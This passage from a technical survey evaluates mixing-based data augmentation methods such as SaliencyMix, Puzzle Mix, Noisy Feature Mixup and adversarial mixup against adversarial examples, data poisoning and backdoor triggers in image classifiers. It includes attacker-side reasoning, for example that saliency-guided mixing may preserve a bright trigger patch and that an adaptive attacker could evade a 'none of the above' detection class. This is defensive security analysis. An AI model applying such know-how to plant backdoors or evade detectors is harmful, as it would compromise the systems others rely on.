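SaliencyMix computes a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of an image attracts a viewer's attention, and cuts a patch around the highest point instead of at random as CutMix does. It then pastes the patch at the same position in the other image and mixes the labels by area.

Uddin and colleagues tried five combinations of where to cut a patch from one image and where to paste it in another. Cutting the most salient part and pasting it at the matching position gave the lowest error. Cutting the least salient part gave much larger errors, wherever they pasted it. Pasting onto the other image's most salient part was worse than pasting at the matching position because it always hid the main object. Pasting onto the least salient part was also worse because it might never hide the object, and some hiding makes the network learn more than one feature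 of each class.

The gain over CutMix was large only without ordinary crops and flips. Without them, a ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-10 fell from 9.44% to 7.59%. With crops and flips, it fell from 3.78% to 3.65%, and a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet fell from 21.40% to 21.26%. The only reported robustness test was FGSM on ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 31.0% to 32.96%.

Kim, Choo and Song (2020), in *Puzzle Mix*, went further by rearranging both images:

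x̃ = (1 − z) ⊙ Π₀ᵀx₀ + z ⊙ Π₁ᵀx₁

The mask z divides the picture into a grid and sets whether none, half or all of each cell comes from the second image. Π₀ and Π₁ move cells within each image, so that an important part the mask would have hidden can appear elsewhere. An optimisation chooses the mask and the moves to show as much salient content as possible, with penalties for ragged masks and long moves. The label is again mixed by area, and the second image's share is the average of z. Puzzle Mix measures saliency by the gradient of the network's loss, so it needs one extra forward and backward pass per batch.

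Kim and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 with a wide ResNet (WRN-28-10) and a PreAct ResNet-18. The accuracies below are calculated from their error rates. FGSM could change each pixel value by 8/255.

| Training | WRN, clean | WRN, FGSM | ResNet-18, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.9% | 36.1% | 11.1% |
| Mixup | 81.7% | 43.4% | 29.9% |
| Manifold Mixup | 82.6% | 39.3% | 26.9% |
| CutMix | 82.5% | 20.7% | 13.6% |
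| Puzzle Mix | 84.1% | 36.3% | 20.5% |
| Puzzle Mix with attacked images | 84.0% | 52.8% | 42.9% |

Puzzle Mix has the best clean accuracy, but on the wide network it is no more robust to FGSM than standard training. On Tiny ImageNet it is slightly less robust, with 7.5% accuracy compared with 8.2% for standard training. The "adversarial robustness" claimed in the abstract comes from the version in the last row, which perturbs each image with probability 0.1 before mixing. This adds almost no computation because Puzzle Mix has already computed the gradient. Even that version was only 9.8% accurate under seven-step PGD.

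SaliencyMix and Puzzle Mix act only during training, so the trained network's gradients, which FGSM uses, already reflect their effect, although FGSM is a weak attack. An adaptive test with poisoned data would need poisons computed to account for the mixing, and neither paper tests poisoned data.

Using saliency to guide mixing could even help a backdoor attacker. CutMix weakens small triggers partly because many of the pieces it cuts don't contain the trigger. But a bright trigger patch may be the most salient part of an image, and it may also have the largest gradient in a network that has begun to learn the backdoor. SaliencyMix or Puzzle Mix would then tend to keep the trigger. AttentionMix avoided this by blending the most salient region instead of pasting it whole, after a filter had set aside the most suspicious images.

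### Mixing hidden features

A network turns an image into increasingly abstract features. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) mixes these features instead of the pixels, an idea that Zhang and colleagues had already tried. At each training step, the method chooses a layer at random and passes two images through the network up to that layer. It then averages their features, passes the result through the remaining layers and trains on the mixed label. An average of features might be more meaningful than an overlay of two photographs.

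The evidence for this is inconsistent. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, mixing helped in the first two positions but not in later ones. Guo and colleagues found that moving their mixing method to the last hidden layer increased its CIFAR-10 error from 3.52% to 4.94%. *k-Mixup Regularization for Deep Learning via Optimal Transport* (2021), which pairs images from two groups so that partners are close together, reports worse accuracy for some choices of layer and concludes that the choice may need tuning.

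Manifold Mixup raised accuracy under FGSM attack on CIFAR-10 to 77.5%, compared with 36.3% for standard training and 71.5% for ordinary mixup. It gave no significant improvement against PGD. The paper says this was expected, since mixing covers only the directions between examples and an attacker can use any direction. The k-mixup experiments also used FGSM, because PGD is so much more effective that improvements "seem less relevant in practice". This means that FGSM was chosen because it makes the differences visible.

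Feature mixing might also do little against Convex Polytope poisons, which already rely on linear behaviour in feature space.

### Adding noise to the mixture

Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Feature Mixup*, combined feature mixing with two kinds of noise:

h = (1 + σ_m·ξ_m) ⊙ [λ·g(x₁) + (1−λ)·g(x₂)] + σ_a·ξ_a

Here g(x) is the output of the chosen layer, or the image itself if mixing happens before the first layer. The random noise ξ_m scales each value up or down, and the random noise ξ_a is added. Setting both noise levels to zero gives Manifold Mixup.

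Mixup penalises steep slopes only in the directions of other images, while the added noise penalises them equally in all directions. This is because the average of (∇f·ξ)² is ‖∇f‖² when the noise ξ has independent values with variance 1. Lim and colleagues proved that their loss contains such a term. They also extended the theorem on mixup and adversarial loss to noisy features, under similar assumptions about two classes and locally linear networks.

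Smoothness in every direction doesn't stop an attacker who picks the worst direction. Noise of size σ in each of d values typically moves the output by σ·‖∇f‖. A perturbation of the same total length, σ·√d, along the gradient moves it √d times as far, or about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values.

The experiments fit this. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows accuracy at the strongest level of each random disturbance. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

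| Training | Clean | White noise | Salt and pepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Standard on noisy images | 94.4% | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| Mixup | 95.6% | 71.8% | 55.2% |
| CutMix | 96.3% | 32.4% | 54.7% |
| Puzzle Mix | 96.3% | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Manifold Mixup | 95.7% | 67.6% | 57.6% |
| Noisy Feature Mixup | 95.4% | 83.0% | 73.3% |

Noisy Feature Mixup is clearly the best against both disturbances, and its clean accuracy is less than a point below CutMix's. A natural comparison is mixup with noise added only to the images, but the CIFAR-10 results Lim and colleagues report for that method are identical to its CIFAR-100 results in every column, so one row is probably a copying error. On CIFAR-100, it reached 46.7% under the strongest white noise, compared with 55.3% for Noisy Feature Mixup.

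They also tested seven-step PGD at several perturbation limits. Their networks resisted it better than networks trained with mixup or Manifold Mixup, neither of which helped much. Adversarially trained networks were more robust to the attack but less accurate on clean images and under salt-and-pepper noise.

### Letting a network choose the mixture

Another approach is to learn how to mix images. Guo and colleagues' AdaMixUp adds a network, with the same design as the classifier, that predicts a range of mixing weights for each pair of images. A second network, the intrusion discriminator, learns to tell mixtures from real images. AdaMixUp trains both networks so that the mixtures stay distinguishable from real images, which should keep them away from real images with other labels.

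AdaMixUp lowered the test error on all eight datasets. On CIFAR-10 the error was 3.52%, compared with 4.24% for mixup, and on the small-crop ImageNet it was 49.2%, compared with 54.9%. The discriminator mattered most on CIFAR-100, where removing it increased the error from 20.97% to 24.75%, close to the 25.6% from standard training. However, AdaMixUp also trains on the unmixed images, which may explain some of its advantage over mixup.

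The learned weights show how different this goal is from defence. On CIFAR-10, the range proposed for a pair of images averaged only 0.03 wide, so the mixing weight was almost fixed and an attacker would have little randomness to plan for. When Guo and colleagues allowed three images, the learned rule gave the third only about 2% to 6% of the mixture. Adding the third image improved clean accuracy slightly, but it would hardly dilute poison in the other two. They did not test any attack.

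Other learned operators search for difficult mixtures. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (2022) describes AutoMix, which trains one part of the network to create mixtures and another to classify them. *Adversarial AutoMixup* (2023) makes this training adversarial, with a generator that creates mixtures to increase the classifier's loss. The survey also describes Adversarial Mixing Policy, which shifts the mixing weight slightly in the direction that increases the loss but leaves the mixed label unchanged, so that the label is deliberately slightly wrong.

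Adversarial mixing methods search for the worst mixture of training images, while an attacker searches for the worst change to an image, and the two search spaces hardly overlap. A shift in the mixing weight, for example, has one degree of freedom, compared with 3,072 for an attack on a CIFAR-10 image. A similar search, MaxUp with random cutouts, did give useful protection against adaptive poisoning, but it lowered clean accuracy by six points.

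*inversedMixup* (2026), a method for text, corrects the label after mixing. It mixes the numerical representations of two sentences, turns the result back into a readable sentence and asks a large language model to assign it a single class. Intrusion was common in these sentences at every mixing ratio. The right label was sometimes that of one original sentence and sometimes that of neither. The new labels improved accuracy.

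An image version would need a labeller that could interpret strange composite pictures. A defender with such a labeller could also use it to correct false labels in the original data, without mixing anything. Correcting labels would achieve little against clean-label poisons, since their labels already look right. The six-image mosaics that Bassam and colleagues tested in the same year avoid one source of intrusion more simply, because they place images side by side instead of overlaying them.

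### Mixing differently attacked images

Two master's theses from the US Naval Postgraduate School tried to make one mixing method cover many attacks. Andrianopoulos (2023), in *Exploring Neural Network Defenses with Adversarial Mixup*, gave a CIFAR-10 network an eleventh class, "none of the above". The training examples for it are blends of a clean image x and an attacked copy x′ of the same image, with some noise:

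x̃ = a·x + (1−a)·x′ + noise, with a between 0.2 and 0.8

The extra class is meant to form a buffer around each real class, so that the network assigns an attacked image to it and triggers an alarm. An attack succeeds only if the network chooses another real class.

Andrianopoulos trained nine such networks, each on images from one kind of attack, and tested them on 100 images per attack. The results depended heavily on the attack used in training. A network trained on fresh one-step PGD images let through 5% of attacks on average, across eight attacks with up to ten steps. A network trained on stored ten-step PGD images let through 22%. AutoPGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, fooled that second network 73% of the time, so even a close variant of the training attack could get past the buffer. Clean accuracy also falls if the buffer comes too close to the real classes. Two networks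 trained on attacks with very small perturbations lost six and seven points.

Kallis (2023), in *Detecting and Defending Against Different Families of Adversarial Example Attacks*, tried to widen the buffer by mixing three attacks into each image. The method, 3-Mix, uses

x̃ = a·x + (1−a)·(x′₁ + x′₂ + x′₃)/3

where the three attacked copies come from the Carlini–Wagner attack, DeepFool (which looks for the nearest class boundary) and Square Attack. Kallis then tested ten attacks, again on 100 images each. Nine of them succeeded about 2% of the time on average, compared with 75% against a network trained with ordinary mixup. The tenth was JSMA, which alters the most influential pixels one after another and can make changes large enough to see. It succeeded 65% to 100% of the time, depending on its settings. The protection thus carried over to six attacks that 3-Mix had not trained on, but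 not to one that makes a different kind of change.

Even the low figures are doubtful, because some of the attacks were apparently not working properly. In the first thesis, an undefended network kept 89% accuracy under ten-step PGD with perturbations limited to 8/255, although the accuracy of such networks normally falls to almost zero. In the second, AutoPGD succeeded against the mixup network only 3% of the time, while AutoAttack, which includes two versions of AutoPGD, succeeded every time.

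The tests in both theses also weren't adaptive. A standard attack pushes an image out of its correct class, and the nearest other class is usually the extra one. An attacker who knew about the extra class would try to avoid it, for example by aiming at a particular wrong class and penalising "none of the above".

### No set of changes covers every threat

The designer of any defence that trains on altered images has to choose which alterations to include. Adversarial training usually includes all changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. A 4 × 4 patch that turns black pixels white changes only 48 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, but it changes each of them by 255 steps, about 32 times the limit. A slight warp can also far exceed this limit along sharp edges, where moving the picture by one pixel can turn black into white. Both changes leave the object recognisable but lie far outside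 the set used in training.

Raising the limit doesn't solve this. If an attacker may change every value by half of the full range, every picture can become the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell the classes apart. Yet that limit is still too small to include a patch that turns black pixels white. A defender has to combine several smaller sets of changes, such as faint noise, small patches and slight warps. Each set takes up training time and network capacity, and an attacker can still look for a change that none of them includes.

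In the available tests, good protection against one kind of perturbation is a poor guide to protection against others. CutMix weakens small backdoor patches, but in Lim and colleagues' experiments it made a network much more sensitive to white noise. Adversarial training at 8/255 worked against several kinds of unlearnable noise but not against the single-pixel kind. The usual ranking of Noisy Feature Mixup and adversarial training reversed under salt-and-pepper noise. These comparisons involve different networks and goals, so they don't measure precisely how well protection transfers.

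Some attacks are themselves a form of mixing. A blended backdoor trigger averages an image with a fixed pattern and gives the result the attacker's label. As with a patch, mixup makes the pattern fainter but keeps its link to the label. This may be why mixup had almost no effect on one blended trigger in the tests reported in *Neural Attention Distillation*. The tampered version of AugMix used the augmentation itself to install a backdoor.
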